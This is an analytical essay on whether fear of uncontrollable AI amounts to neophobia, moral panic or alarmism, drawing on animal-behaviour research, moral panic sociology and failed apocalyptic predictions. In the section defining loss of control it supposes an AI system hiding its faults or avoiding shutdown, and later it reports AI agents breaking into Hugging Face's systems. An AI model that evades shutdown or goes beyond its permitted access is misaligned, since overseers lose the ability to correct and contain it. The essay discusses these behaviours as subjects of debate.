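# Is fear of uncontrollable AI a form of neophobia? The charge of alarmism and the replies to it

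## What it means to call fear of uncontrollable AI neophobia

Neophobia is fear or dislike of something because it is new or unfamiliar. Some computer scientists have warned that artificial intelligence could escape human control, and some commentators have replied that this warning is neophobia, arguing that people were also afraid of looms, electricity and television and got over it. The reply makes a claim about why people are afraid, which is that AI is new to them, and a prediction that AI will not escape human control.

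Manfred Kets de Vries, a professor of leadership development at the business school INSEAD, makes the charge plainly in *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?*, published in the school's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, on 22 August 2024. He writes that history shows significant progress has always met scepticism "or even neophobia". His examples are the British textile workers who broke looms and knitting frames, the early electricity customers who passed round stories of electrocution, the worry that television would make people violent, the worry in the 1960s that robots would replace workers, and the same worry about personal computers up to the 1990s. In hindsight, he says, all these inventions brought great advantages, and most led to other and often better jobs.

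AI has become "the new bogeyman", he says, because people are afraid of what they don't understand and films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already taught them to fear it. He argues that the idea that AI will overthrow humanity rests on a misconception, because AI is only a tool for making people more productive, like the stone axe and the telephone. In his view, the serious threat is other people who misuse it.

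### Rats, birds and toddlers

The English word "neophobia" dates back to at least 1886, according to its A.Word.A.Day entry, but its scientific use began with research on rats. If someone puts an iron strip or a block of wood where wild rats forage, the rats usually avoid it. Zoologists in the 1940s called this the "new object reaction", and S. A. Barnett renamed it neophobia in 1958.

Wallace and Barnett (1990), in *Avoidance of New Objects by the Black Rat, Rattus rattus*, studied what triggers the reaction by running wild black rats in a maze with four arms. When they swapped a familiar object for a different one, the rats entered that arm as readily as before. When they put an object into an arm that had been empty, most rats hesitated, and some kept hesitating for the whole twelve days. Only rats of species that live alongside people show this prolonged avoidance, which fits the suggestion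 that it evolved where people hunt rats, since a rat that avoids every new object also avoids traps.

This caution has drawbacks as well as benefits. In *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia*, Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) timed how long 1,439 birds of 136 species took to touch familiar food, with and without a strange object beside it. Migratory species were warier than species that stay put, as expected if wariness helps animals that pass through unfamiliar places. But wary birds also miss new food and nesting sites. Wariness may also shorten an animal's life. In *Fear of novelty in infant rats predicts adult corticosterone dynamics* (2003), male rats that had been neophobic in infancy were 60% more likely to die at any given time than their bolder brothers.

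In children, "neophobia" usually refers to food. Białek-Dratwa, Szczepańska and colleagues (2022), in *Neophobia*, describe the refusal of unfamiliar food between the ages of two and six as a natural stage that needs no treatment if it runs its course. This refusal once kept people from eating anything poisonous, but a child who doesn't outgrow it today eats too few fruits and vegetables.

In the research from which the term comes, neophobia is a habit of caution that can help or harm, depending on how dangerous new things are in a given place. But Kets de Vries defines it as "the irrational fear or dislike of anything new or unfamiliar". Under that definition, someone must judge a fear irrational before calling it neophobic.

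Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) report in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* that zoologists have no agreed definition of neophobia. One of the stricter definitions they cite is avoidance of a thing "solely because it has never been experienced" and is unlike anything the animal has experienced. They give the example of a three-headed dragon. Nobody has ever met one, and most people would hesitate to approach one, but more because it resembles a large predator than because it is new. People could likewise fear AI mainly for reasons other than its novelty, so the fact that AI is both new and feared is not enough to make the fear neophobia.

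Dorfman and colleagues argue that no animal perceives anything as wholly new, because the brain classifies each new thing by its similarity to earlier ones. On this view, part of what looks like fear of the new is fear carried over from something old. This is a problem for Kets de Vries's argument, which relies heavily on films. If *The Terminator* is why people fear AI, they fear it because it resembles a story they know well.

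### Technophobia, alarmism, panic and Luddism

Critics of AI fear use several other words almost interchangeably with neophobia, and the differences affect what a critic would have to prove.

Technophobia is fear or dislike of advanced technology, whether or not it is new. Someone who has hated telephones for forty years is technophobic, but telephones are no longer new enough to them for the hatred to count as neophobia. Cleveland Clinic's *Technophobia* page lists the powers of AI among the things technophobes may fear. Technophobia is not a diagnosis in DSM-5, the standard American psychiatric manual, but some clinicians treat it like a specific phobia, which is a fear out of proportion to the actual danger. That test works for spiders because people know roughly how dangerous they are, but it is much less useful for AI because people disagree about how dangerous it is.

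Questionnaires have a similar problem. The original Technophobia Scale, as *Technophobia and Its Associated Factors Among Registered Nurses in China* describes it, has five dimensions, and one of them is "cybernetic revolt". A person who worries about machines turning on people therefore scores as more technophobic, however good or bad that person's reasons are. (The Chinese version of the scale has no such dimension.)

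Alarmism means warning of a danger in stronger terms than the evidence supports. It is a fault in what people say, whereas neophobia and technophobia concern what they feel, so a person can be alarmist or afraid without being both. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, alleges alarmism more than neophobia. It presents AI as "the latest in a series of panics", and the earlier panics include a 1964 article announcing an age of famine and warnings in the 1970s that the Earth could not sustain four billion people. Neither of these was about a new technology. If they are the right comparisons, the trouble with AI fear is that it is a bad forecast, and the novelty of AI has little to do with it.

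Sociologists call a surge of public concern about a supposed threat to society a moral panic when they judge that the concern exceeds the actual threat. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) prefers the word "technopanic" and quotes a definition that covers any intense response by the public, politicians or academics to the arrival or use of a medium or technology. Read literally, that definition includes responses that turn out to be right.

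"Luddite" now means someone who opposes technological progress, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in disputes over pay, working conditions and the quality of the goods. They make an odd example of neophobia. William Lee had built a stocking-knitting machine by 1589, according to Atlas Obscura, so the knitting frame was more than two centuries old when the raids began. Some of the other machinery was newer, and Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* counts shearing frames and mechanical looms among the disruptive new technologies that the Luddites opposed. But the workers who smashed knitting frames were attacking a long-established machine because they objected to how their employers used it.

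### What people are afraid of

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer acts against its user's wishes, but this is not loss of control because the user can close the window.

The worry is mainly about systems more capable than people. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes artificial general intelligence, which can do any cognitive task a human can, from superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds in virtually every domain. People control ordinary software by noticing when it goes wrong and fixing it or switching it off. A system that plans better than its operators might hide the fault or avoid being switched off, if its goals gave it a reason to. It would not need to be conscious or malicious to do so, although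 Kets de Vries describes the fear as one of AI turning into "a conscious organism".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Some people put loss of control in that category because a system that nobody can stop might kill everyone or take the important decisions out of human hands for good. In a March 2023 *Time* article quoted by Skeptic magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about this danger for more than two decades, said the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Many who share the worry give much lower odds. A loss of control also need not be existential. For example, a program that nobody could stop might spread through a company's network for a week until engineers rebuilt the machines.

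Most public unease about AI is about things other than losing control of it. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) names job displacement, bias and misalignment with human values, and only misalignment bears directly on control. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults and found that technophobia, fear of losing work to AI, and fear of AI dominating humans were distinct factors, meaning that answers were more closely related within each group of questions than across groups. A survey that finds people "anxious about AI" could be measuring any of the three.

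Kets de Vries uses the phrase "a loss of control" to cover deepfakes, misinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and he names Russia and North Korea as governments that already exploit AI's darker uses. In cases like these the AI does what its operator wants, and the danger comes from the operator. Job loss is a different problem again, since a machine that obeys its owner perfectly can still put people out of work. He mentions an uncontrollable, self-learning AI as a separate, more existential fear, but none of his five historical examples is about a machine that people could not switch off. Three are about jobs, one is about electrocution and one is about violence on television. They may be decent evidence about whether AI will cause lasting unemployment, but they are much weaker evidence about loss of control.

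He may also be right that misuse is the most serious threat. Loss of control would then be less serious, but not necessarily minor.

### Three claims inside the charge

Someone who calls fear of uncontrollable AI neophobia is usually asserting all of the following:

- Newness causes the fear.
- The fear exceeds the evidence.
- The danger is therefore small.

Whether newness causes a fear, whether the fear exceeds the evidence, and whether the danger is real are separate questions. A rat may refuse to go near a metal object in a barn because the object is new. Whether its fear exceeds the evidence depends on how many of the new metal objects in that barn are traps. Whether the rat is in danger depends on whether this one is a trap, regardless of why the rat is afraid.

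A fear can also be stronger than the evidence supports even when its object is familiar, as when someone still panics on every flight after thirty years of flying. A person can fear something for poor reasons and turn out to be right. Concern about an improbable danger is not necessarily excessive either. If the chance of human extinction were one per cent, most people would still want somebody to work on it.

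The claims also need different kinds of evidence. Testing whether newness causes the fear requires studying the people who have it, for instance to see whether it fades as they get used to AI. Judging whether the fear is excessive requires comparing it with what is known about the risk. Estimating the size of the danger requires studying the machines and the people who build and run them. The "therefore" adds an inference from what caused a belief to the conclusion that it is false, and philosophers who study debunking arguments disagree about when this inference is justified.

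Kets de Vries does make an argument about AI itself, that it is nothing more than a tool. If that is true in the sense he needs, it settles most of the matter without his references to the bogeyman and the Luddites, and if it is false, those references can't make up for it.

People disagree about which parts of the charge of neophobia are true. Kets de Vries and those who agree with him hold that fear of AI repeats earlier false alarms and is about as credible as they were. Other critics say that people who profit from the alarm manufacture it, which would make newness at most a minor cause. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio reply that the danger is real, and that their concern comes from how engineers build AI systems and how those systems behave. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, the technology behind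 current AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Both have worked on neural networks since the 1980s, so the technology is familiar to them, though the speed of its recent progress surprised them.

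## How sociologists explain technology panics, and how far AI fits them

People who call the fear of AI a panic are using a concept that sociologists have long studied. Stanley Cohen developed the idea of moral panic in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, and later researchers extended it to fears about radio, television and smartphones. Their models are good for describing how a fear spreads and why similar fears keep returning, but much less useful for showing that a fear is mistaken, which requires measuring the danger separately.

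### Cohen's moral panic

In the early 1960s two groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers, skirmished at English seaside resorts. Cohen thought the fights were much like the brawls of earlier years, and what he ended up explaining was the enormous reaction to them. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's account of a panic into six steps:

1. People come to see a condition, an episode or a group as a threat to society's values and interests.
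2. The mass media present the threat in a stylised and stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people condemn it.
4. Accredited experts announce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities develop ways of coping or, more often, fall back on existing ones.
6. The condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

Cohen called the target of a panic a folk devil. A moral entrepreneur is a person or group that campaigns to have something recognised as a threat. With the Mods and Rockers, newspapers exaggerated what had happened, predicted worse, and used the two names so often in this way that they came to signify danger. Parliament toughened a drugs law it was already passing and brought in one on criminal damage. Cohen argued that adults, who had mixed feelings about Britain's new affluence, were reacting to what these young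 people stood for as much as to what they did.

He allowed that the target of a panic might be new or might have existed for years before anyone paid attention to it, so a moral panic need not involve neophobia. His sixth step also includes the possibility that the problem gets worse.

### Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria

Cohen described a sequence, but in 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered something closer to a checklist, with five criteria: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportionality and volatility. Critcher illustrates their approach with the American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which the sociologist Joel Best had studied.

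Concern means a rise in worry that shows up in opinion polls, press coverage or lobbying. Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety. Hostility means people treat some group as an enemy, in this case the psychopathic stranger. Consensus means a fair part of society agrees that the threat is real, serious and the fault of that group. Americans agreed enough for two federal laws to follow, in 1982 and 1984. Disproportionality means the concern is greater than the objective harm justifies. Campaigners said 1.5 million American children vanished or were abducted every year, and journalists later attacked the credibility of such claims. Volatility means the concern flares up and dies down quickly, as this one did from 1985.

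Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that "the concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality". Only disproportionality separates a panic from a justified reaction. A city that learns that a factory has been poisoning its water will also show concern, hostility and consensus, and the uproar may end as soon as the factory closes.

### Radio and Orben's cycle

Kirsten Drotner, a professor of media studies, used the term "media panic" for a narrower phenomenon. In her account, every new mass medium starts a public debate about social and cultural norms, and some of these debates become heated enough to count as panics. On this view, an argument about comic books is partly an argument about how to bring up children, and people may need to have that argument even if comics are harmless.

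In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the Cambridge psychologist Amy Orben asks why such panics keep coming back, and she begins with radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, and by 1936 children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged six to sixteen. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and she compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. She reported that the children who consumed more of these dramas were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and had worse general health.

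In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, who directed the Child Study Association of America, complained about radio that "no locks will keep this intruder out". She made this complaint even though she observed in the same article that parents had felt much the same about the cinema, the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback.

Orben calls the first stage of her cycle "panic creation". A technology becomes popular and starts to fill children's time, and people connect it with whatever social change already troubles them. Technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and society can do little to steer it, contributes to the panic. In one study Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

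In the next stage, political outsourcing, politicians look good by standing up to a new industry on behalf of children, but they leave scientists to find the answers. When Americans worried about television, a government task force reviewed the research and concluded that violent programmes were a major contributor to violent behaviour. Orben objects that important earlier studies had found no increase in aggression.

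The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start by asking whether the new one harms children in general. Over the years they move on to better questions, such as which children are affected and by what content, but when another technology arrives they start over. In this way, researchers have linked radio to anxiety, comics to maladjustment, video games to aggression and smartphones to depression.

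In the final stage there is no progress and a new panic begins. The evidence arrives too late to guide policy, and by then public attention has moved to a newer technology. Radio illustrates the first and last stages better than the middle two, because scientists played only a small part in the radio debate. Large research programmes came later, with television.

Orben says that evidence did not calm the public in any of these cases and that society simply moved on. So the fact that nobody now worries about radio dramas shows that people lost interest in the question. It is only weak evidence that Preston was wrong, though he may well have been.

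### What Orben concluded

Orben complains that research on technology is slow, repetitive and wasteful, and that governments therefore fail to steer technology when they should. She doesn't treat the history of technology panics as a reason to relax about new technology. She writes that technologies harmful enough to need curtailing might not be here yet, but "it is just a matter of time until they are".

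Orben relies here on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time people can see a technology's unwanted effects, society has built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. By the time the evidence is conclusive, it can therefore be too late to act. Orben also rejects the opposite policy of restricting a technology until its makers prove it harmless, because she thinks this could block useful inventions. She suggests that panels of experts, or "science courts", could recommend policies on incomplete evidence while other researchers monitor the results and correct mistakes.

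In 2025 Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University went further in the journal *Science*. According to the University of Cambridge's account of their paper, they describe a feedback loop in which technology companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists who lack money and data. Those scientists cannot produce good causal evidence in time, so governments struggle to regulate, and unregulated companies have even less reason to fund research. Orben and Matias argue that companies use the slow pace of science to resist intervention, and Matias compares them with the oil and chemical industries. Their examples include generative AI, which reached millions of people before its makers had completed basic safety tests. They propose that when a company obstructs research, regulators should need less evidence before they start testing remedies.

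None of this supports the fear of losing control of AI in particular. But Orben's cycle does not show that worries about technology are false. She thinks the cycle makes it hard for society to recognize the worries that are true.

### The tech panic cycle

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that argues for the use of data and AI, used a similar diagram to give the opposite advice. In May 2023 its director, Daniel Castro, and a co-author applied a four-stage "tech panic cycle" to generative AI. Their report traces such panics back to the printing press and urges policymakers to hold off regulating. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, which announced the report in *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the “Height of Hysteria”* (2023).

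Castro and Alan McQuinn had first drawn the cycle in 2015, for fears about privacy. The slides for *The Sky is Not Falling* (Castro, 2015) divide it into four stages: trusting beginnings, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. The transitions between them are the "point of panic", the "height of hysteria" and the "point of practicality". In the first stage, few people have the technology and few worry about it. Then, according to ITIF (2015), "privacy fundamentalists" raise the alarm. ITIF's examples run from the portable Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones.

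The two cycles have the same general shape, but Orben tries to explain how politicians, scientists and parents keep a panic going, whereas Castro and McQuinn mostly blame the people who give the warning. ITIF (2015) also states that dire warnings about privacy "routinely fail to materialize", and builds this into its curve, where fears can only deflate after the height of hysteria. The curve has no path for a warning that proves correct, such as one that leads to a safety law or one that people ignore until the damage is done. Anyone who places AI on this curve therefore assumes that the warnings about it are exaggerated.

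The 2023 report at least made a testable prediction. If the panic was close to its height in May 2023, it should have begun to deflate afterwards. But in November 2026, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) described protests against AI in India, Britain and France, temporary bans on building data centres from San Francisco to Thailand, and students booing speakers who mentioned AI at graduation ceremonies. Castro could reply that the cycle has no timetable and that the peak came later than expected. However, if the peak can come at any time, the cycle is little help to policymakers deciding when to ignore a warning.

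### How well fear of AI fits

AI easily meets the criterion of concern. The AI researcher Luccioni and the philosopher LaCroix cite polls in which most Americans oppose the expansion of data centres, and collect headlines about AI killing all humans within a decade. But much of this concern is not about loss of control. Posters at the protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use.

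AI also attracts hostility, but the target is unusual. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, the Montréal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. Cohen's folk devils were people with little power, such as teenagers, whereas AI companies are among the richest in the world. Sociologists disagreed about a similar case, bankers after the financial crash of 2008. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, reports that Cohen was willing to count corporate wrongdoers as folk devils, while Critcher thought bankers were too powerful and too deeply embedded in the system for a panic about them to last. On Critcher's view, a panic about AI companies should be nearly impossible.

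Fear of losing control of AI fits the criterion of consensus poorly. Goode and Ben-Yehuda required only a minimum of agreement, and opposition to data centres probably reaches it, since Luccioni and LaCroix call it one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 American midterm elections. But there is no such agreement about loss of control. Some leading researchers warn of extinction, others dismiss the idea, and company heads promise cures for diseases and an age of abundance. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, suggests that modern societies produce fewer panics of the old kind and more culture wars, in which the accused have defenders and both sides get a hearing. The dispute about AI looks more like a culture war than a panic of the old kind.

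Concern about AI has also been less volatile than we would expect from the models, which define panics as short-lived. Britain's first panic about mugging lasted thirteen months. ITIF was already writing of near-hysteria about AI in May 2023, and three and a half years later the public reaction was still growing. This counts against calling it a panic, but it isn't decisive, because some panics come in series. Garland's examples are drugs and child abuse, where each new alarm built on the last.

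Earlier technology panics also differed from the fear of uncontrollable AI in who was thought to be at risk. They were mostly about leisure, and about harm to children or some other group with little power. The social critics, journalists and researchers involved seemed, in a phrase Orben quotes, "interestingly immune" to the danger themselves, whereas no one who warns of human extinction claims to be immune.

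Some worries about AI fit the older pattern closely. Luccioni and LaCroix point to fears that AI companions will replace human relationships, which they say research has often found exaggerated, and to alarm over student cheating after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. A parent who thinks a chatbot will ruin a teenager's friendships is in much the same position as a parent who worried about radio in 1935, but it does not follow that the same is true of a computer scientist who thinks a future system might resist being switched off.

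### Warnings from the makers

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the main people spreading talk of catastrophe about AI are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Radio manufacturers did not tell the public that radio might destroy civilisation. Luccioni and LaCroix call the reaction to AI an inverted panic because, in Cohen's model, outsiders who want to defend the social order attack a deviant group. They describe the folk devil in the AI case as a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products".

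Luccioni and LaCroix think the term "AI" is so vague, covering chatbots, climate models, data centres and imaginary superintelligences, that people come to picture a single agent with a will of its own. In their view, protesters who treat AI as one menacing thing help companies make it seem enormously powerful, and talk of catastrophe draws attention away from energy use, surveillance and the treatment of workers. They regard public anger about such harms as justified, so they do not dismiss the whole reaction as a panic.

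A panic that the makers of a product encourage is less novel than they suggest. Garland describes how producers of Acid House records tried to provoke a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves to get free publicity. Goode and Ben-Yehuda had also considered an "elite-engineered" model, in which a powerful group stirs up panic about an issue it knows is exaggerated, though they thought elites usually played a marginal part. The inversion does not show whether AI companies profit from alarm, which is a question about evidence and motives.

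The inverted model also leaves out independent scientists who give the warning, such as Hinton and Bengio. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention revered researchers who warn of existential risk, and open letters with thousands of signatures. A company head's interest in a claim doesn't discredit an independent scientist's reasons for making the same claim.

Their main argument for calling the fear of catastrophe excessive is that the catastrophe is speculative, while other harms are already happening. This is a reasonable argument for giving present harms attention first, but a weak argument that catastrophe is improbable, because every disaster that does happen was speculative beforehand.

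### Proportionate to what?

The main difficulty with all these models is the criterion of disproportionality. To find that a reaction is out of proportion, someone has to know the size of both the reaction and the threat. With missing children this was possible, at least in principle, because investigators could count the children. Nobody can measure the threat from superhuman AI this way, because nobody has built such a system and observed how often it escapes human control.

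Estimates of the risk from AI can differ so much that the same reaction looks absurd to one person and inadequate to another. With roughly eight billion people alive, a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone means 800 million expected deaths, while a one in a million chance means 8,000. The first figure would easily justify a large international effort at prevention, but the second is smaller than the toll of many ordinary dangers that get little attention. Counting headlines and protests cannot show which estimate is closer to the truth.

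A critic who says "this is a panic, so the danger is small" is therefore arguing in a circle, because calling the reaction a panic already assumes that the danger is small. Someone convinced that the danger is large can make the reverse mistake and see every doubt as denial. Garland, drawing on Cohen's later work, treats denial as the opposite of panic, a failure to react when a reaction is due.

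Even an actual event may not settle the matter, because each side can fit it into its existing estimate of the threat. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People who worry about loss of control can cite this as an early example of it. Luccioni and LaCroix cite it as a failure of corporate security that talk of "rogue" agents helped excuse.

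Garland acknowledges the objection but does not think it destroys the concept. He separates questions of fact from questions of value, arguing that researchers can measure rates of conduct, damage and even the size of some risks, while people will go on disagreeing about how wicked something is. Where evidence is available, it can change a researcher's mind. The historian Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet. He found that it was common and often worse than people imagined, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

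Specialists have been more hesitant than newspaper columnists to call a reaction a moral panic when the evidence is missing. Garland thinks the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 seemed to meet all five criteria. Yet when a journalist interviewed Best, Goode and Jenkins six months later, all three declined to call it a moral panic. Garland attributes this mostly to respect for the dead and the grieving, and partly to uncertainty about how many more attacks might follow. Some years later, when that was clearer, other writers applied the label.

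### Ungar's alternative and the defenders' replies

Sheldon Ungar, a sociologist at the University of Toronto, argued in 2001 that moral panic was the wrong model for a growing class of fears. He drew on the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who used "risk society" to mean a society preoccupied with hazards that its own science and industry create. In a passage that Garland quotes, Ungar wrote that moral panics usually concern the "moral failings of dispossessed groups", whereas risk society issues involve "diverse interest groups contending over relatively intractable scientific claims". In Critcher's summary of the other contrasts, the older panics were local, the powerful often steered them, and they seemed to have a remedy, while the newer anxieties are global, often start among ordinary people and have no definitive solution.

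In a moral panic, blame falls on a weak group and stays there, whereas in a risk society companies, regulators and scientists blame one another. Ungar also observed that many risk-society issues concern the future, so the question of whether concern is disproportionate can hardly arise.

Loss of control fits this description better than it fits Cohen's. It is a physical danger that experts dispute, it would affect everyone, and the people responsible for it are powerful. The fit is imperfect, since many of the warnings come from industry leaders. Putting AI in the same class as climate change or nuclear accidents also does not show that the danger is real, because people can be wrong about technical hazards as well as about teenagers' behavior. Ungar's distinction leaves that question to those who study the hazard.

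Sean Hier defended the moral panic model against Ungar in 2003, replying that the two kinds of fear have more in common than Ungar allowed, and that a society anxious about risk can be expected to produce more moral panics. Garland agrees that the contrast can be exaggerated, because arguments that begin with a danger to health often become arguments about how people ought to live. Arguments about AI can also become moral ones, as when people accuse artists who use it of cheating. Critcher defends the model as an ideal type, a simplified pattern for starting an analysis, and says that no one has yet devised a better tool.

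In the third edition of his book, Cohen defended the model by saying that its purpose is to test whether people are distorting and exaggerating an issue, and that an exaggerated problem may still be real. A researcher could apply this test to AI by comparing headlines about extinction with the studies behind them, or by checking whether a campaign had inflated a statistic. The findings could show that particular journalists and campaigners had been alarmist, but they would not change the probability of losing control of AI.

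Cohen also came to think that some moral panics might be good. In *Whose side were we on?* (2011), he examines the claim that researchers of moral panic must take sides on which panics are good and which are bad, and notes that the panics they study are "invariably bad". David and colleagues report that he was thinking of subjects such as torture and genocide, about which people may not be panicking enough. Critcher considers a good moral panic a contradiction in terms.

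Other sociologists have tried to redefine panic without disproportionality, so that a researcher can study how a fear spreads without first deciding whether it is justified. This removes the circularity, but critics of AI fear may not want the new definition, because showing that the fear is a panic would then leave open whether it is justified.

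## The view that AI fear repeats earlier false alarms

Critics of AI fear point out that people have often predicted that technology would destroy civilisation, and that this has never happened. Their argument does not depend on the concept of panic.

Several commentators made this argument in September 2026, after a run of warnings from inside the AI industry. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies and countries to cooperate on pacing development. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, attributes the new round of alarm largely to Coxon's resignation, and says he worries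 more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

### The argument in full

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, gives the most careful version in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). It runs roughly like this:

1. People keep predicting that technology will soon destroy civilisation.
2. So far, every one of these predictions has failed.
3. People are disposed to make and believe such predictions whether or not the danger is real.
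4. So the fact that many people expect disaster from AI is weak evidence that disaster is coming, and the prediction deserves little credence without strong evidence specific to AI.

Someone who accepted only the first two steps could reply that AI differs from coal or the bomb. The third step is meant to block that reply, because if the same disposition produces all the alarms, the bad record of the old ones is a reason to doubt the new one.

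How much an alarm should increase our estimate of the danger depends on how often people raise false alarms. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that people would raise an apocalyptic alarm over 90% of the technologies that could end civilisation and 60% of those that could not. Someone who gave a technology a 1% chance of being that dangerous should then increase the figure only to about 1.5% on hearing an alarm. If people raised alarms over just 1% of the technologies that could not end civilisation, the same alarm should increase the figure to nearly 50%.

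Landau-Taylor's own history suggests that people don't raise such alarms over every new technology. Trains, mass production and electric light produced no popular fear of the end of the world, and fears about nanotechnology and particle accelerators never spread far. He thinks an alarm catches on when it fits the idea of industry destroying itself through hubris and when capable activists promote it. If so, an alarm's popularity is still poor evidence of how great the danger is.

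He doesn't think this settles the matter. He says each prediction has its own reasoning and people should judge it on its technical merits. He concedes that, logically, the failure of popular predictions may have little bearing on the abstract case made by more rigorous thinkers. But he wants an argument with no missing steps, and he thinks the AI argument has a gap between "this is possible in principle" and "this is happening soon". In one of his examples, a 2020 forecast, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed what she called a "relatively unrealistic path" to transformative AI because that path was simpler to analyse.

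Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, made the argument more bluntly in a 2017 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He cited the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions", but anyone who calculates that rate for predictions of human extinction will get zero, because a correct prediction would leave no one alive to calculate it.

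### A century of predicted ends

According to Landau-Taylor, the first popular fear of a technological apocalypse appeared right after the First World War. Writers and politicians reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive until a war destroyed civilisation. The Second World War was terrible, but it killed roughly the same share of Europeans, about 7%, as the Thirty Years' War had with pikes and muskets. He estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War.

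After 1945 the predictions became more specific. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea of cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radioactive fallout, and people came to fear that a nuclear war would poison the whole planet. *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and runaway pollution. In the 1980s the main fear was nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun and ruins harvests. Landau-Taylor says people wait twenty or thirty years for a predicted apocalypse, then lose interest without settling the argument.

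These cases aren't equally good evidence. The famines that Paul Ehrlich predicted did not happen by the date he gave. Nuclear winter is a prediction about what would follow a large nuclear war, and since there has not been one, civilisation's survival is not evidence against it. Landau-Taylor does offer evidence against the models, pointing out that smoke from the Gulf War oil fires of 1991 did not rise as predicted, and that wildfire smoke in 2017 cleared from the stratosphere faster than the models implied.

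In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists past alarms, almost all of them predictions about war. After 1945 the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was close at hand, and the diplomat Joseph Grew called a future war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. When the Cold War ended peacefully, Mueller says, the focus of "cosmic alarmism" shifted to Japan, then to China and terrorism, and now to AI.

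Marie Boran's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) gives examples closer to AI. In the 1940s, newspapers called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they could soon become "the monster in control". Alan Turing, the mathematician who first worked out the theory of such machines, said on BBC radio that we should expect them to take control. Boran replies, "We're still here". That is a fair reply to the newspapers, which said "soon", but a weaker one to Turing, who gives no date in the words Boran quotes.

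Boran also recalls "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume the living world. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler raised it in two paragraphs of a 1986 book and by 2004 wished he had never coined the term. Britain's Royal Society judged the threat too remote to concern regulators. The alarm was false at least about timing. But nobody built the machines, so the case can't show what happens when people build something they fear.

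In the CSIS essay, James Lewis's list of catastrophes that never occurred strangely includes a pundit's 2019 forecast that a pandemic would rapidly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The predicted death toll may have been too high, but a pandemic did arrive within months of the forecast.

### The ten per cent forecast

Mueller also complains that today's alarmists are more "cagey" than Morgenthau was. He says they give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, so if humanity survives they can claim they were 90% right.

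He has a point about the test, because ten years without extinction would barely distinguish between forecasters. If one person puts the chance of extinction in that decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, survival would favour the second by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999/0.9). But this is true of every forecast of an unlikely event, including the accurate ones. Such forecasters can be tested on their other predictions, such as what AI will be able to do by a given date.

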